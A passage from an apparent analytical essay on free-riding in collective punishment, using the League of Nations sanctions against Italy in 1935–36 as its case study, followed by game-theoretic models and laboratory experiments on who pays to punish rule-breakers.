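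The clearest free-riding in the case was on military risk. All members would have gained from a League that could stop an aggressor, but Britain would have borne most of the military risk. Hoare complained in the House of Commons in December 1935 that only Britain had shown any willingness to prepare for the military side of sanctions. He had just lost his post over the policy he was defending, but Smith's reading of the Cabinet papers supports his claim.

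Some evidence suggests, however, that Britain might not have had to fight entirely alone. In early February 1936 Eden reported that Britain and seven other governments agreed on how to interpret the military support due under Article 16. The Ashburton Guardian's *Oil Sanctions* (1936) lists the seven as France, Greece, Turkey, Yugoslavia, Czechoslovakia, Romania and Spain. Agreeing on an interpretation was still much less than promising to send ships.

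More help would probably not have changed British policy completely. A secret government study in June 1935 had found no British interest in Ethiopia vital enough to require resisting an Italian conquest. Smith also found that the British government routinely dismissed the idea of fighting Italy to stop its war in Ethiopia. More allies would have made a war less dangerous for Britain, but ministers might still have thought Ethiopia was not worth fighting for.

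### Oil from outside the League

American oil exports to Italy rose about sevenfold from the last five months of 1934 to the same months of 1935, according to the figures in Hansard's *Italy and Abyssinia*.

| US oil exports to Italy (barrels) | 1934 | 1935 |
|---|---|---|
| August | 54,471 | 249,944 |
| September | 102,442 | 169,236 |
| October | 21,486 | 501,776 |
| November | 94,018 | 596,772 |
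| December | 75,674 | 990,485 |
| Total | 348,091 | 2,508,213 |

Exports to Italy's African colonies went from almost nothing to 221,643 barrels.

The Roosevelt administration had tried to discourage this trade. The Spectator (1935) reported in late November that Roosevelt had warned American shippers that they traded with either side at their own risk. His interior secretary, Harold Ickes, was asking exporters to limit their oil sales, though he could not forbid them. Strang writes that American neutrality law prevented the administration from imposing an embargo.

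By March 1936 US petroleum exports to Italy had fallen to 170,655 barrels, according to Hansard's *Petroleum United States Exports*. That was about a sixth of December's figure but still more than twice the monthly average for late 1934. One month's figure is not enough to show that the appeals had worked.

The United States had never joined the League, so it had broken no promise. But its exporters could take over any trade that members gave up, so members had a reason to refuse an oil embargo even if they wanted Italy to lose. A member that refused because its sacrifice would be useless was not free-riding.

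Members could also use the United States as an excuse. When the League's experts reported in February that an embargo depended on American exports, one American comment was that the report "merely passes the buck back to America" (*America and Oil Sanctions*, a newspaper dispatch). Venezuela, an oil exporter inside the League, was still not applying Proposals III and IV. Gilbert, the American consul in Geneva, told Washington that he understood the experts' draft had mentioned this and that Venezuela's representative had got the reference removed.

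Ristuccia points out that the League never imposed an oil embargo on Italy, although the economist Charles Kindleberger later used the episode to show how free-riders defeat sanctions. In Kindleberger's account, the League imposed oil sanctions in 1936 and the large American companies stopped selling to Italy. The price then rose so high that small companies hired tankers and supplied the Italian army at a good profit. Ristuccia also notes that Kindleberger gave no sources for the prices or for how the companies behaved.

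Ristuccia accepts that high prices would have tempted companies to defy an embargo. He puts the rise in Italian oil prices between June and November 1935 at "above 50 per cent", but his own index shows 41%. He thinks any extra profit would have disappeared as more American companies began selling to Italy. Felice Guarneri, an Italian trade minister, recalled that the large oil companies had promised to keep supplying Italy on normal terms even under an embargo.

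### Could a coal or oil embargo have worked?

If an embargo by League members could have worked, their failure to impose one is stronger evidence of free-riding or unwillingness. Ristuccia tested whether one could have worked by estimating what would have happened if the League had banned coal and crude oil sales to Italy from 18 November 1935 until the sanctions ended. He assumed that every country except Germany and the United States took part, that Germany sold Italy no more coal than it actually did, and that the United States kept its oil exports at peacetime levels.

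He began with coal, of which Italy had used about 13.5 million tonnes in 1935. He added 5% to be cautious and estimated that about 78% of a year's demand fell between November and June, when homes needed heating.

| Coal, November 1935 to June 1936 | Million tonnes |
|---|---|
| Demand | 11.0 |
| State railways' stocks | 2.9 |
| Italian mines | 1.0 |
| Imports from Germany | 4.7 |
| Shortfall | 2.4 |

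A 22% shortfall would have been disastrous if every user had lost the same share. But industry needed only 6.4 million of the 11 million tonnes, so the government could have made households and other users bear most of the cuts. Ristuccia thought it could have cut their use by at most a third, leaving a gap of 0.9 million tonnes. Cutting the output of textiles, construction and building materials by 15% would have saved another 0.3 million.

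Mussolini had already halted new building in August 1935. Ristuccia concluded that Italy could have lasted until about November 1936 without coal from League members, as long as Germany kept selling it coal. His estimate left out private companies' stocks, which Guarneri said would last about six months.

For crude oil, he built a statistical model from monthly data for 1930 to 1935. It related the amount of crude that Italy imported per unit of industrial output to wages, the prices of oil and other imports, industrial equipment and the season. He then used the model to estimate demand from March to June 1936, when he expected stocks to have run out. The estimates averaged about 15,700 tonnes a month.

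The result depended on the definition of "peacetime" American exports. The highest monthly delivery before the sanctions was about 11,415 tonnes, in August 1934. At that level, American crude would have met 72% of Italy's demand, and industrial output would have fallen by 28%. If the Italian government had doubled the price of oil relative to wages, it would have reduced demand enough for industry to keep running almost normally. But the average peacetime delivery was only about 2,000 tonnes a month. Ristuccia estimated that industrial production would have fallen by 80% if the United States had kept to that average.

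These estimates are rough. The model implies that Italy would have wanted no crude in June 1936, which is hard to believe. Italy imported an average of about 25,000 tonnes of crude a month that year, well above the model's estimate for the spring.

In the published version of this research, *The 1935 Sanctions against Italy*, Ristuccia (2000) was more hopeful. He found that Italy was vulnerable to an embargo that included fuel oil and oil residuals, the heavy oils used as raw material for cracking, a refining method. He argued that the League could have succeeded if the United States had merely kept its exports of each product at peacetime levels.

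The two versions differ mainly because they cover different kinds of oil. The working paper left out refined products, and crude made up only about 6% of the oil Italy bought in 1935, according to incomplete Italian customs figures. Fuel oil made up about 70% of Italy's supplies in 1932–34, and the United States had provided only 8.5% of it in the years before the crisis. If American exports had stayed at that level, Italy could not have replaced most of its fuel oil.

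Both versions require American restraint, but in late 1935 American exports were far above peacetime levels. Ristuccia believed Britain and France could have persuaded the United States to join in, but he called this a personal opinion.

Even a successful oil embargo would have hurt Italian industry long before it stopped the army. Italy had at least 700,000 tons of oil in storage at the end of 1935, enough to supply the war for nearly two years if the army had priority. According to a later account by Hitler's interpreter, Mussolini told Hitler in 1938 that oil sanctions would have forced him out of Ethiopia "within a week". The stocks make this hard to believe, unless Mussolini would have given in to save Italian industry.

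### Sanctions that needed more time

Baer (1973), in *Sanctions and Security*, argues that League members thought limited sanctions had a fair chance of pushing Italy into a negotiated settlement, given enough time, and did not see them as an empty gesture. Political events and the collapse of Ethiopia's army upset their timetable.

Strang estimates that the boycott of Italian goods would have taken roughly a year to exhaust Italy's foreign currency and force it to abandon the war. Italian troops entered Addis Ababa less than six months after the boycott began. On this view, the sanctions could have failed even if every member had carried them out faithfully.

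But League members had chosen slow sanctions partly to save themselves money. According to Ristuccia, the major powers favoured gradual pressure in the 1930s because it gave the target time to reconsider and spared the sanctioning countries unnecessary hardship. Ethiopia's delegate warned the Assembly in October 1935 that any delay might make the measures ineffective. Ristuccia writes that later writers on sanctions agree with him, because delay gives the target time to find other suppliers and makes each participant more tempted to cheat.

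Strang gives three reasons why the League did not impose an oil embargo, which might have worked faster. An embargo might have provoked an Italian attack, France wanted to keep its informal military alliance with Italy, and the League needed American help to make it work. He does not list free-riding, though the risk of an attack was a burden that members could have shared.

### How much free-riding explains

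Farrell makes the strongest claim for free-riding, calling perceptions of it the immediate cause of the failure. Smith's findings partly support this, since Britain would go only as far as France did and did not trust others to help if Italy attacked. But Farrell counts any attempt to push costs or risks onto another country as free-riding, and also treats the German threat, domestic politics and the interests of government departments as important.

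Free-riding only partly explains why the sanctions failed. Most members did not free-ride on the trade sanctions, even when these cost them money, but they left Britain to face most of the military risk, and the richer ones avoided paying for their neighbours' losses. This helps to explain why the League stopped at measures that needed a year to work. Laval's wish to keep Italy as a partner explains his reluctance better than free-riding does. Free-riding is also a weaker explanation for the American position, because the United States had never agreed to take part.

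These causes have different remedies. Firm promises of ships and money might have made Britain bolder and eased the losses of Greece, Romania and Yugoslavia. But they would have done little to persuade a French government that needed Italy's support against Germany, and they would not have stopped American companies from selling oil.

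## When does it pay a state to punish?

In 1935 Britain had the naval power to hurt Italy badly and joined the trade sanctions, but its ministers would not risk a war over Ethiopia. The article in which Thompson named the sanctioners' dilemma includes a small game about a state in roughly that position. All the players know what the others have done and what each stands to gain or lose, so detection is perfect.

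### One sanctioner and one onlooker

The game has three states: a possible violator, a powerful state that might punish it (the sanctioner), and a third state that stands for the rest of the international community. The violator first chooses whether to keep or break the rule. If it breaks the rule, the sanctioner punishes or ignores the violation. If the sanctioner punishes, the third state supports or opposes the punishment.

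Suppose the violator would lose 4 by keeping the rule and 6 under sanctions. The sanctioner loses 4 if the violation goes unpunished. By punishing, it loses 3 in trade or money (the material cost), plus 2 in political trouble if the third state opposes the punishment.

| Outcome | Violator | Sanctioner |
|---|---|---|
| The violator keeps the rule | −4 | 0 |
| It breaks the rule and the sanctioner ignores this | 0 | −4 |
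| The sanctioner punishes with support | −6 | −3 |
| The sanctioner punishes against opposition | −6 | −5 |

Game theorists solve a game like this by working backwards from the end. If the third state will support sanctions, the sanctioner loses 3 by punishing and 4 by doing nothing, so it punishes. The violator can predict this. It would lose 6 by breaking the rule and only 4 by keeping it, so it complies.

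If the third state is going to oppose sanctions, the sanctioner loses 5 by punishing and only 4 by doing nothing. It therefore does nothing, and the violator breaks the rule without losing anything.

A state punishes a violation despite other states' opposition only when the violation hurts it more than the combined material and political losses from punishing would. When the violation hurts it less than the material losses alone would, it never punishes, whatever other states think. British ministers seem to have put a war over Ethiopia in this second category, since their own study had found no vital British interest there.

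If the third state supports the sanctions, it may face criticism for backing something that others regard as unlawful or self-serving, but opposing them offends a powerful country. Suppose it would lose 1.5 by supporting them and 1 by opposing them. It then opposes them, but the sanctioner can win it over with a favour worth slightly more than the difference of 0.5. That brings the sanctioner's total cost to a little over 3.5, still below 4, so punishing is again the better choice. Thompson observes that such side-deals widen the range of cases in which a state will punish. But the sanctioner here has only 1 to spare after the material cost, and if winning support took more than that, it would do better to let the violation go.

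Better information helps mainly with the third state. Supporting sanctions is riskier when the rules are vague or the violator's conduct is ambiguous, and Thompson argues that international institutions can reduce both problems. They can also show that a sanctioner is acting in good faith, because a state that only wanted to bully its neighbour would be less willing to accept the delay and scrutiny. Perfect detection might therefore cut the political cost in the example from 2 to 0, but the material cost would remain 3.

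No state ever imposes a sanction in this game. If the threat is credible, the would-be violator obeys, and if it isn't, the sanctioner does nothing. Real governments do impose sanctions, because they misjudge one another, and Thompson warns that this makes the historical record misleading. Historians mostly study the hard cases, such as Italy in 1935, in which the threat of punishment had already failed. That case doesn't show how many other invasions the League's threat prevented, and nobody has a good way of counting them.

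Thompson is more hopeful than the numbers above might suggest, because a state can also lose by doing nothing. If it lets one violation pass and others copy the violator, it may lose the benefits of the rule for years. By punishing, it can gain a reputation as both a defender of the law and a tough opponent, and it may please voters or industries that want the rule enforced.

But the game leaves out the main difficulty, free-riding on punishment. Only one state in it can punish, and the third state can only applaud or complain, so the sanctioner cannot leave the punishing to another state.

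### When one punisher is enough

*Volunteer's Dilemma* (Diekmann, 1985) describes a game in which several people benefit if any one of them acts, but each would rather someone else did. *Heterogeneous groups overcome the diffusion of responsibility problem in social norm enforcement* (Przepiorka and Diekmann, 2018) applies this game to punishing rule-breakers.

In the example of the ten states, staying out was always the better choice, but in the volunteer's dilemma a state would act if it were sure that no other state would.

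Let *U* be what each state gains if at least one state punishes the violator, and *K* what a state loses by punishing, with *K* smaller than *U*. There are *n* states, and each punishes with probability *q*.

- A state that punishes gets *U* − *K* for certain.
- A state that waits gets *U*, unless all the others wait too. The chance of that is (1 − *q*)^(*n* − 1), so on average waiting brings *U* × [1 − (1 − *q*)^(*n* − 1)].

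If one of these were larger, every state would always choose it. States hesitate between the two only when they are equal, which requires

(1 − *q*)^(*n* − 1) = *K*/*U*, and therefore *q* = 1 − (*K*/*U*)^(1/(*n* − 1)).

The violator escapes if all *n* states wait. The chance of that is (1 − *q*)^*n*, which equals (*K*/*U*)^(*n*/(*n* − 1)).

The table gives the results when punishing costs half of what it gains each state.

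| Number of states | Chance that a given state punishes | Chance that nobody does |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 25% |
| 5 | 16% | 42% |
| 10 | 7% | 46% |
| 50 | 1% | 49% |

With ten states, the violator has almost an even chance of escaping punishment, although all ten know what it did. The penalty would have to be nearly twice the violator's gain to deter the violation.

The violator's chance of escape never rises above *K*/*U*, however many states there are. So once there are more than a few states, the cost of punishing matters more than their number. If punishing cost a state a tenth of what each state gained from it, the violator would escape 1% of the time with two states and about 8% of the time with ten.

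The states gain nothing from having partners here. Each gets *U* − *K* on average, the same as if it always punished the violator alone. The losses when nobody punishes cancel out the gains from sometimes leaving punishment to others.

The percentages are better read as a measure of how unsure each government is about what the others will do than as governments choosing at random. The game also has equilibria without this uncertainty, in which one particular state always punishes and the others never do. With ten states there are ten such equilibria, and the difficulty is knowing which one applies. A treaty could settle this by naming the responsible state in advance. That state would then have a reason to act, because it would know that no other state was going to.

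How well this fits collective security depends on the penalty. No single country could have ruined Italy by refusing to buy its goods, but Britain could have closed the Suez Canal more or less alone.

Some punishments cost each state less when others join in. *The Volunteer's Dilemma with Cost Synergies* (2025) models this with a cost that falls exponentially as the number of volunteers rises. Suppose punishing a violation costs a lone state half of what it gains from the punishment, two states a quarter each, and three an eighth each. Ten states would then leave a violation unpunished about 23% of the time, compared with 46% if the cost stayed at half. If the cost to a lone punisher is low enough, a large group is more likely to punish than a small one.

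In *Welfare in the Volunteer's Dilemma*, Battaglini and Palfrey let players differ in ways that the others can't observe. A larger group may then be less likely to produce a volunteer, yet its members are better off on average. As the group grows, each member's welfare approaches that of a member with the lowest possible cost of volunteering. In collective security, this gain goes to the states that could punish, including those that wait, but not to the victim if no state stops the aggressor.

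### States that would pay alone

In 1965 the economist Mancur Olson used the term "privileged group" for a group in which one member gains enough from a public good to justify providing all of it alone. Thompson applies the idea to sanctions, with a hegemonic power as the member most likely to bear the burden.

Olson calls a group privileged if at least one member would gain by providing the collective good alone. A group in the volunteer's dilemma more than meets this test, because every member would gain by punishing alone. The group still lets violators go because each member can leave the punishing to any of the others.

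A group does better when one member stands out as the candidate to punish. Przepiorka and Diekmann consider a group in which punishment is worth 50 to everyone, but a "strong" member loses 25 by punishing and any other member loses 35. In the equilibrium where each member punishes only some of the time, the strong member surprisingly punishes least often. Because it loses less by punishing, it would hesitate only if it were fairly confident that the others would act, so the others must punish more often. But that equilibrium is not evolutionarily stable. In the stable one, the strong member always punishes and the others never do, whatever the size of the group. Groups in their laboratory came to rely on the strong member in much this way.

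Inequality can therefore produce punishment and free-riding together, as in Wolford and colleagues' model of a great power and its partners. In their model, unlike in the games above, each defender knows its own costs of war but not the others'.

A coalition in Wolford and colleagues' model can fail in two ways. The partners may leave the fighting to the great power, or the members may doubt one another's willingness to fight. The great power's dominance within the coalition affects which of these problems weakens deterrence, and determines whether the coalition gains or loses from having more members or more capable ones. These two changes have opposite effects, so a treaty organisation can't assume that recruiting and rearming will both strengthen its threat. Greater uncertainty about the great power's costs can help or harm deterrence, depending on how firm its commitment was beforehand.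 Wolford and colleagues use the model to explain why American allies in Europe and East Asia responded differently to Donald Trump's election in 2016.

Perfect detection would not prevent this second kind of failure, because inspectors can count missiles but cannot measure how many casualties a foreign cabinet would accept. A privileged group is also vulnerable because it depends on one state to punish, and that state may lose interest in the victim or be the aggressor itself.

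### Punishing the states that don't punish

If no state will punish alone, the members can try to penalise those that fail to help punish. Axelrod (1986), in *An Evolutionary Approach to Norms*, tested a version of this idea in a computer simulation. Galan and Izquierdo (2005), in *Appearances Can Be Deceiving*, rebuilt the simulation and ran it for much longer.

The simulation has 20 agents, and each gets chances to defect. When an agent defects, it gains 3 points and every other agent loses 1. Before each chance, the program draws a random probability that any given agent will see the defection. An agent that sees it can punish the defector, in which case the defector loses 9 points and the punisher loses 2.

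Each agent has two traits, boldness and vengefulness. It defects if its boldness is greater than the chance of being seen, and its vengefulness is the probability that it punishes a defection it has seen. After four rounds, the program makes two copies of each of the highest-scoring agents, drops the lowest-scoring ones, and introduces a few random mutations.

An agent loses a lot by punishing defectors, and agents that never punish enjoy the same protection. Agents that punish therefore tend to die out, after which defecting becomes advantageous and the norm against it collapses.

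Axelrod then added what he called a metanorm. An agent that saw another agent ignore a defection could punish that agent too, again taking away 9 points and losing 2 itself. He ran this version five times, for 100 generations each time, and the norm held in all five runs.

Galan and Izquierdo ran the simulation 1,000 times for up to a million generations. The norm was almost always in place after 100 generations, as in the original, but it usually collapsed in the long run.

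In their explanation, agents that have become timid defect only when hardly anyone can see them. The program uses the same probability for seeing a defection and for seeing somebody ignore it, so an agent that lets a nearly invisible defection pass will probably get away with it and save the 2 points. Such agents multiply until too few punishers are left to deter bold agents.

Perfect detection would close this way out, because nobody could hide a failure to punish. But the simulation can't show what would happen next, because its rules make certain detection enough to prevent defection. No agent is bold enough to defect when it is certain to be seen, even in a population that never punishes anybody.

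The norm can also collapse even if nobody hides anything. While nobody defects, vengefulness doesn't affect an agent's payoff, so it can drift downwards by chance. When somebody does defect, few agents may be willing to punish them. A treaty might have the same problem if its members had not needed to punish anyone for decades and nobody knew whether they still would.

The size of the program's penalties is one reason it makes metanorms look stronger than they probably are among states. An agent can earn at most 3 points a round by defecting, but it can lose up to 3,078 for failing to punish others. When Galan and Izquierdo cut the points that punisher and punished each lose in these second-level punishments to a tenth, which they thought more realistic, the norm quickly collapsed.

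The other is that a single trait controls both kinds of punishment, so an agent that punishes defectors also punishes those who fail to punish them. Governments can do one without the other. About fifty of them applied sanctions to Italy, but there is little sign that they penalised Austria or Hungary for refusing to take part.

### Threats that hold in a repeated game

Axelrod's agents copy whatever has worked rather than calculating. Game theorists have asked whether players who do calculate would punish one another if they expected to keep meeting indefinitely. The ten states in the earlier example decided only once, so a state that stayed out faced no later punishment. If they faced the same decision every year, the others could punish that state in a later year.

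Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, worked out when threats to punish are believable. Broadly, the folk theorem holds that any outcome can be an equilibrium if it gives every player more than the worst the others could force on that player, and if the players care enough about the future.

The hard part of the proof is second-order free-riding. It must be in the punishers' interest to punish, so they need to fear punishment if they don't. The same is true of the players who would punish them, and so on without end.

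Earlier proofs gave players a reason to punish by making each punishment in the chain long enough to enforce the one before. Fudenberg and Maskin show that this can fail when players discount the future, meaning that they give later gains and losses less weight. In one of their examples, the punished player gets 0 in each round while the punisher gets −2. Because punishing hurts more than being punished, it takes a heavier threat to make the punisher act, and an even heavier one to enforce that threat. But a player who discounts the future hardly cares about the hundredth round, so the threats can't keep growing.

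With two players, the solution is for them to hurt each other for a fixed number of rounds and then go back to cooperating. If either stops early, they start the count again.

For games with three or more players, Fudenberg and Maskin add a reward for punishing. After the punishment ends, the players who carried it out receive a little extra in every later round. A player who shirks loses this bonus and becomes the next target.

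This works only if the group can reward some players more than others. Fudenberg and Maskin show that it fails in a three-player game where all players always receive the same amount, because no player can hurt another without being hurt just as much. Peace is somewhat similar, since members can't limit it to those who joined the sanctions. They can limit money and trade preferences in that way, which is a reason to think that the League's quarrel over compensation was about more than fairness.

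Abreu (1988), in *On the Theory of Infinitely Repeated Games with Discounting*, showed that the rules can be very short. They need one path of play for normal conduct and one punishment path for each player, so ten states need eleven paths. A player gets the same punishment whatever it did, and if it resists, the others restart the punishment. A state that attacked its neighbour and a state that only failed to join the sanctions could therefore face identical penalties. This keeps the mathematics simple, but it is hard to imagine the League treating Switzerland, which went on buying Italian goods, as it treated Italy.

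States also don't always deal with the same partners. *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (Kandori, 1992) studies communities whose members keep changing partners, so a wronged member may never meet the offender again. Such a community can still sustain any mutually beneficial outcome if each member carries a label, such as a membership or a licence, and the labels change by a fixed rule according to what members do. A public list of treaty members in good standing could serve as such a label. A country would then know to withhold a favour from a shirker even if the shirking hadn't harmed it.

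### How much the future has to matter

The repeated game gives a simple condition for when punishing is in a state's interest. Let *C* be the state's net loss from punishing now, and *L* what it loses in every later round if the others treat it as a violator for having failed to punish. The discount factor, *δ*, is the weight a state gives next round's losses relative to this round's, so a state with a *δ* of 0.9 gives them nine-tenths of the weight.

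A state that shirks saves *C* at once and then loses *L* in every round from the next one on. Today it values those losses at

*L* × (*δ* + *δ*² + *δ*³ + …) = *L* × *δ*/(1 − *δ*).

It pays to punish if *C* is no larger than this, which means that *δ* must be at least *C*/(*C* + *L*).

In the ten-state example, joining the sanction left a state 2 worse off. If shirking would leave it 0.5 worse off in each later round, joining is worthwhile only if its discount factor is at least 2/2.5, or 0.8. A government with a lower discount factor would shirk and accept the later losses.

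That calculation assumes that the loss lasts forever. If the others relent after some time, a state has to be more patient for punishing to be worthwhile, and at a discount factor of 0.9 the loss would have to last six rounds. Ministers who expect to be out of office in two years may not take all six into account. Threats to punish can also fail in a treaty with a fixed end. Fudenberg and Maskin recall the standard result that in a Prisoner's Dilemma repeated a known number of times, players who are sure of each other's payoffs defect from the start. Nobody can punish a defection in the last round, so everyone defects then whatever happened before, which means that a defection in the round before can't be punished either, and so on back to the first.

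Perfect detection makes the condition easier to meet. If the other members notice a failure to punish only half the time, the expected loss from shirking is 0.25 a round instead of 0.5, and the discount factor must be at least 0.89. If they always notice, the minimum is 0.8. They would then catch a government that announces sanctions but tells its customs officers not to enforce them.

Detection can't raise *L*, however. Austria and Hungary refused openly, and the other members still had to be willing to do something about it.

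Sharing the work widely may help. In *On the repeated volunteer's dilemma with equal cost sharing*, Amir, Liu and colleagues (2026) study a repeated game in which one volunteer is enough but several can split the work equally. A lone volunteer needs no patience, because nobody would do the job if it stopped. Two volunteers need the most, since either could avoid half the work by leaving it to the other. As more join, each avoids less work by dropping out, so the arrangement becomes easier to sustain. They conclude that the best arrangement is for everybody to volunteer.

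All these results show that punishment can be an equilibrium, but they don't show that states will punish. If the ten states repeat their decision every year, another equilibrium is that none of them ever joins, because a state that joined alone would lose 2 each time and get nothing back. Which equilibrium they reach depends on what they expect of one another, and a treaty might shape those expectations.

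The proofs also deal with one shirker at a time. Fudenberg and Maskin assume that if several players deviate at once, everyone ignores it. The proofs still hold, because an equilibrium only requires that no player can gain by deviating alone. In a real treaty, several members may shirk together, and then it is less obvious who is supposed to punish whom.

### Why the punishers might forgive

All the members might also agree to call off the punishment. The economists Joseph Farrell and Eric Maskin studied this problem, called renegotiation, in their 1989 paper *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*. Punishment may hurt the punishers as well as the violator. If everyone would be better off dropping it and starting afresh, members who can talk to each other will presumably do so, and a violator who expects this has no reason to fear punishment.

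The League's members ended their sanctions in July 1936, when keeping them would have meant losing more trade with little prospect of reversing Italy's conquest.

The rewards for punishers in Fudenberg and Maskin's strategies don't remove the problem. A state that punishes does better than one that shirks, but it may still do worse than if everyone had forgiven the violator and gone back to normal.

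Scott Barrett, an economist who studies environmental treaties, concluded in the 1990s that if a treaty's punishments have to survive renegotiation, it can sustain cooperation among many countries only when they have little to gain from cooperating. When the gains are large, the punishers lose too much by suspending cooperation.

Suppose the ten states have to keep up a sanction against an aggressor year after year, and one of them drops out for a year, saving 2. The others can punish it only by suspending their own part in the sanction the following year, while the shirker has to rejoin.

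| Response in the following year | Shirker | Each state that suspends | Each other state |
|---|---|---|---|
| All forgive | 7 | None do | 7 |
| Nine states suspend | −2 | 1 | None left |
| Three states suspend | 4 | 7 | 4 |

If all nine suspend cooperation, each gets 1 instead of 7. They would all rather forgive the shirker, and the shirker would prefer that too, so the threat is not credible. It would be credible in a group of four, where each state gains only 1 from full cooperation and the three punishers would therefore lose nothing by suspending it. But a group that small has much less to lose if cooperation fails.

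One option is to let only a few members punish. When three of the ten suspend, they get 7 each, as much as they would get by forgiving, so they have no reason to agree to let the shirker off. The shirker saves 2 by shirking and then loses 3, which is enough to deter it if its discount factor is at least two-thirds. But the other six members drop from 7 to 4, and together with the shirker they would cancel the punishment if a majority could do so. The arrangement therefore holds only if cancelling requires everyone's consent.

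It is also an odd penalty for a collective security treaty, because the aggressor gets some relief whenever the members punish one of their own. A better penalty would benefit the punishers. Farrell and Maskin found such punishments in the two-player Prisoner's Dilemma, where the player who cheated has to cooperate for a while and get nothing in return. The injured player gains from this and so has no reason to end it early. Among states, a fine or a tariff might work the same way if the punishers kept the money and the tariff did not harm them more than it earned. It would be much harder to find a military punishment that benefits the states carrying it out.

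Another reply is that forgiving a violator may do more harm than it seems to. The objection from renegotiation assumes that states can let one violator off and still be believed when they threaten the next. If other governments conclude that they would be let off too, the members lose some of their power to deter, a long-term loss that Thompson wants sanctioners to take into account. A state would then have a reason to refuse forgiveness if it expects to need the treaty again soon, but not if it thinks the treaty is already finished.

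Joint decisions can also take time, particularly among dozens of governments with different losses, and once a punishment has started, delay keeps it in place. The League's experience supports this only modestly. Its members took six weeks to bring their trade sanctions into force, but eleven days to lift them after deciding to do so.

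## Who pays for punishment in experiments?

In experiments run since the 1980s, mostly with students playing for small sums, many people have paid to punish a stranger they would meet only once. The players in the previous section's games would never do this, because they care only about their own gains.

Toshio Yamagishi ran the first public goods experiment with punishment in 1986. Before contributing to the public good, players decided whether to pay into a fund for punishing free-riders. He later repeated the experiment with 48 four-person groups in North America, and the main findings held. The Americans were more trusting than the Japanese subjects and cooperated more when there was no punishment. The two nationalities did not differ in how much they paid into the fund, though Yamagishi had also expected a difference there.

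### Punishment between individuals

In 2000 the economists Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter published an experiment in which people punished one another directly rather than through a fund. In each round, the four members of a group each received 20 francs in laboratory money and chose how much to put into a common account. Every franc in the account paid 0.4 francs to each member, so a contributor lost 0.6 francs on each franc contributed, while the other three members gained 1.2 francs in total. Each member earned 32 francs if everyone contributed everything, and 20 if nobody contributed.

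In half of the rounds, members could then see what the others had contributed and pay to reduce one another's earnings. One punishment point cost 1 franc and took away 10% of the target's earnings for that round. Further points cost more, and ten cost 30 francs in total.

Contributions declined over time without punishment. When subjects could punish each other, contributions rose from about 60% of the money to about 90% in groups that stayed together, and held steady at about 60% in groups that changed every round. Most subjects punished somebody at least once, even in a version where no two people met twice, so a punisher could not gain from the target's better behaviour later.

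In *On Perverse and Second-Order Punishment in Public Goods Experiments with Decentralized Sanctioning*, Cinyabuguma, Page and Putterman calculated the subjects' earnings from the original data.

| Groups | Francs per round without punishment | Francs per round with punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Same four people throughout | 24.48 | 23.74 |
| New groups each round | 22.24 | 18.98 |
| No two people meet twice | 21.96 | 16.69 |

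Subjects earned more with punishment in the later rounds, but over the whole experiment the extra contributions did not make up for what punishers and their targets lost. Part of the problem was that some people punished high contributors, who received about a fifth of the punishment in two similar experiments that Cinyabuguma and colleagues examined.

Students may also be unusually keen to punish. In *Individual differences in motives for costly punishment*, Claessens, Atkinson and Raihani (2026) tested 2,010 people from representative samples in Britain and the United States. In each of six games, another player could steal 20 pence, and the participant could usually pay 10 pence to destroy 30 pence of that player's money. The most common strategy was never to punish, used by 42% of the British and 45% of the Americans. Of those who never punished, 72% said they would have done so if it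 had been free.

Those who did punish mostly seemed to want to even out earnings. The choices of 265 people exactly fitted a wish to reduce inequality, while those of only 39 fitted a wish to deter thieves or uphold a rule against stealing. But each game was played only once, so participants had no chance to see a thief reform.

### Who punishes those who don't punish?

Axelrod's simulated agents sustained a norm, at least for a while, by punishing those who let violations pass. Cinyabuguma and colleagues gave 128 students at Brown University the chance to do the same. They played in groups of four and could punish one another after each round. At intervals, they also saw how much each person had punished low, average and high contributors over the previous three rounds, and could pay to punish one another based on that record.

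Subjects mostly punished people who had punished others. In one version of the experiment, a subject lost about 29 cents for every dollar they had taken from a low contributor and 86 cents for every dollar they had taken from a high contributor. People who had punished nobody lost less. Both low and high contributors tended to target those who had punished contributors like themselves.

This did some good. By the last round, nobody was punishing the highest contributors any more, and groups earned slightly more than in the earlier experiments. But subjects also cut back on useful punishment, the kind aimed at low contributors. The screens showed who had punished nobody, yet these second-order free-riders still went largely unpunished.

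Mathew found a different attitude among the Turkana, whose raiders run about a 1% risk of dying on each raid. If a raider acts cowardly, his age-mates, a close group of men born within a few years of one another, may beat or fine him. Mathew told Turkana adults stories about an imaginary warrior who sees a comrade act cowardly, and asked what they thought of the warrior. In some versions he punished the coward appropriately, and in others he did nothing, punished too harshly or punished an innocent man.

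People disapproved far more of the warrior who did nothing than of the one who punished fittingly, and even more of the one who punished too harshly or wrongly. They were also more likely to object if the punisher had not consulted others or did not belong to the group responsible for punishing the offender. They thought worse of a man who retaliated after a deserved punishment than after an undeserved one.

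The Turkana therefore have norms about punishment that the Brown students seemed to lack. Mathew suggests such norms may fade in societies where courts and police do most of the punishing. However, the evidence for these norms comes from opinions about imaginary people, and nobody reported a real case of the Turkana directly punishing someone for failing to punish. Mathew thinks failures to punish may be rare or hard to see, or that milder consequences may be enough to prevent them.

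### Leaving it to the strongest

The volunteer's dilemma, in which one punisher is enough, predicts that each person will punish less often as the group grows. Przepiorka and Diekmann tested this with 252 students in Zurich. One player could steal 50 units from each of two or five others. If any victim paid 25 to punish the theft, all the victims got their money back.

When all victims had the same costs, each victim punished 47% of the time in groups of two and 24% in groups of five. Yet thieves were not noticeably safer in the larger groups. If the victims acted independently, at least one would have punished about 72% of the time in groups of two and 75% in groups of five. The theory had predicted a fall from 75% to 58%, but students in groups of five punished more often than predicted.

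When punishing cost one victim 25 and each of the others 35, the victim with the lower cost punished 88% of the time in groups of two and 73% in groups of five. Larger groups took longer to settle into this pattern. In rounds 11 to 15, the figures were 90% and 84%, and the difference was no longer statistically significant.

The strong member in this game still gained by punishing, since it cost 25 to recover 50. Diekmann and Przepiorka (2015), in *Punitive preferences, monetary incentives and tacit coordination in the punishment of defectors*, ran a similar game in groups of four and found that members left the punishing to the strongest even when that person lost money by it. People may therefore leave punishment to the strongest member partly because everyone can see who that is.

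### A fund that fines those who don't pay

Pool punishment, the method in Yamagishi's experiment, means paying into a fund before anyone has broken the rule. Members pay even if there is never anybody to punish, but the fund exposes second-order free-riders early, because the others can see who has paid. When individuals punish each other directly, a member who would punish a violator looks the same as one who wouldn't until someone breaks the rule.

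The fund can then apply the same penalty to a member who doesn't pay as to one who breaks the rule, so there is no endless chain of punishments.

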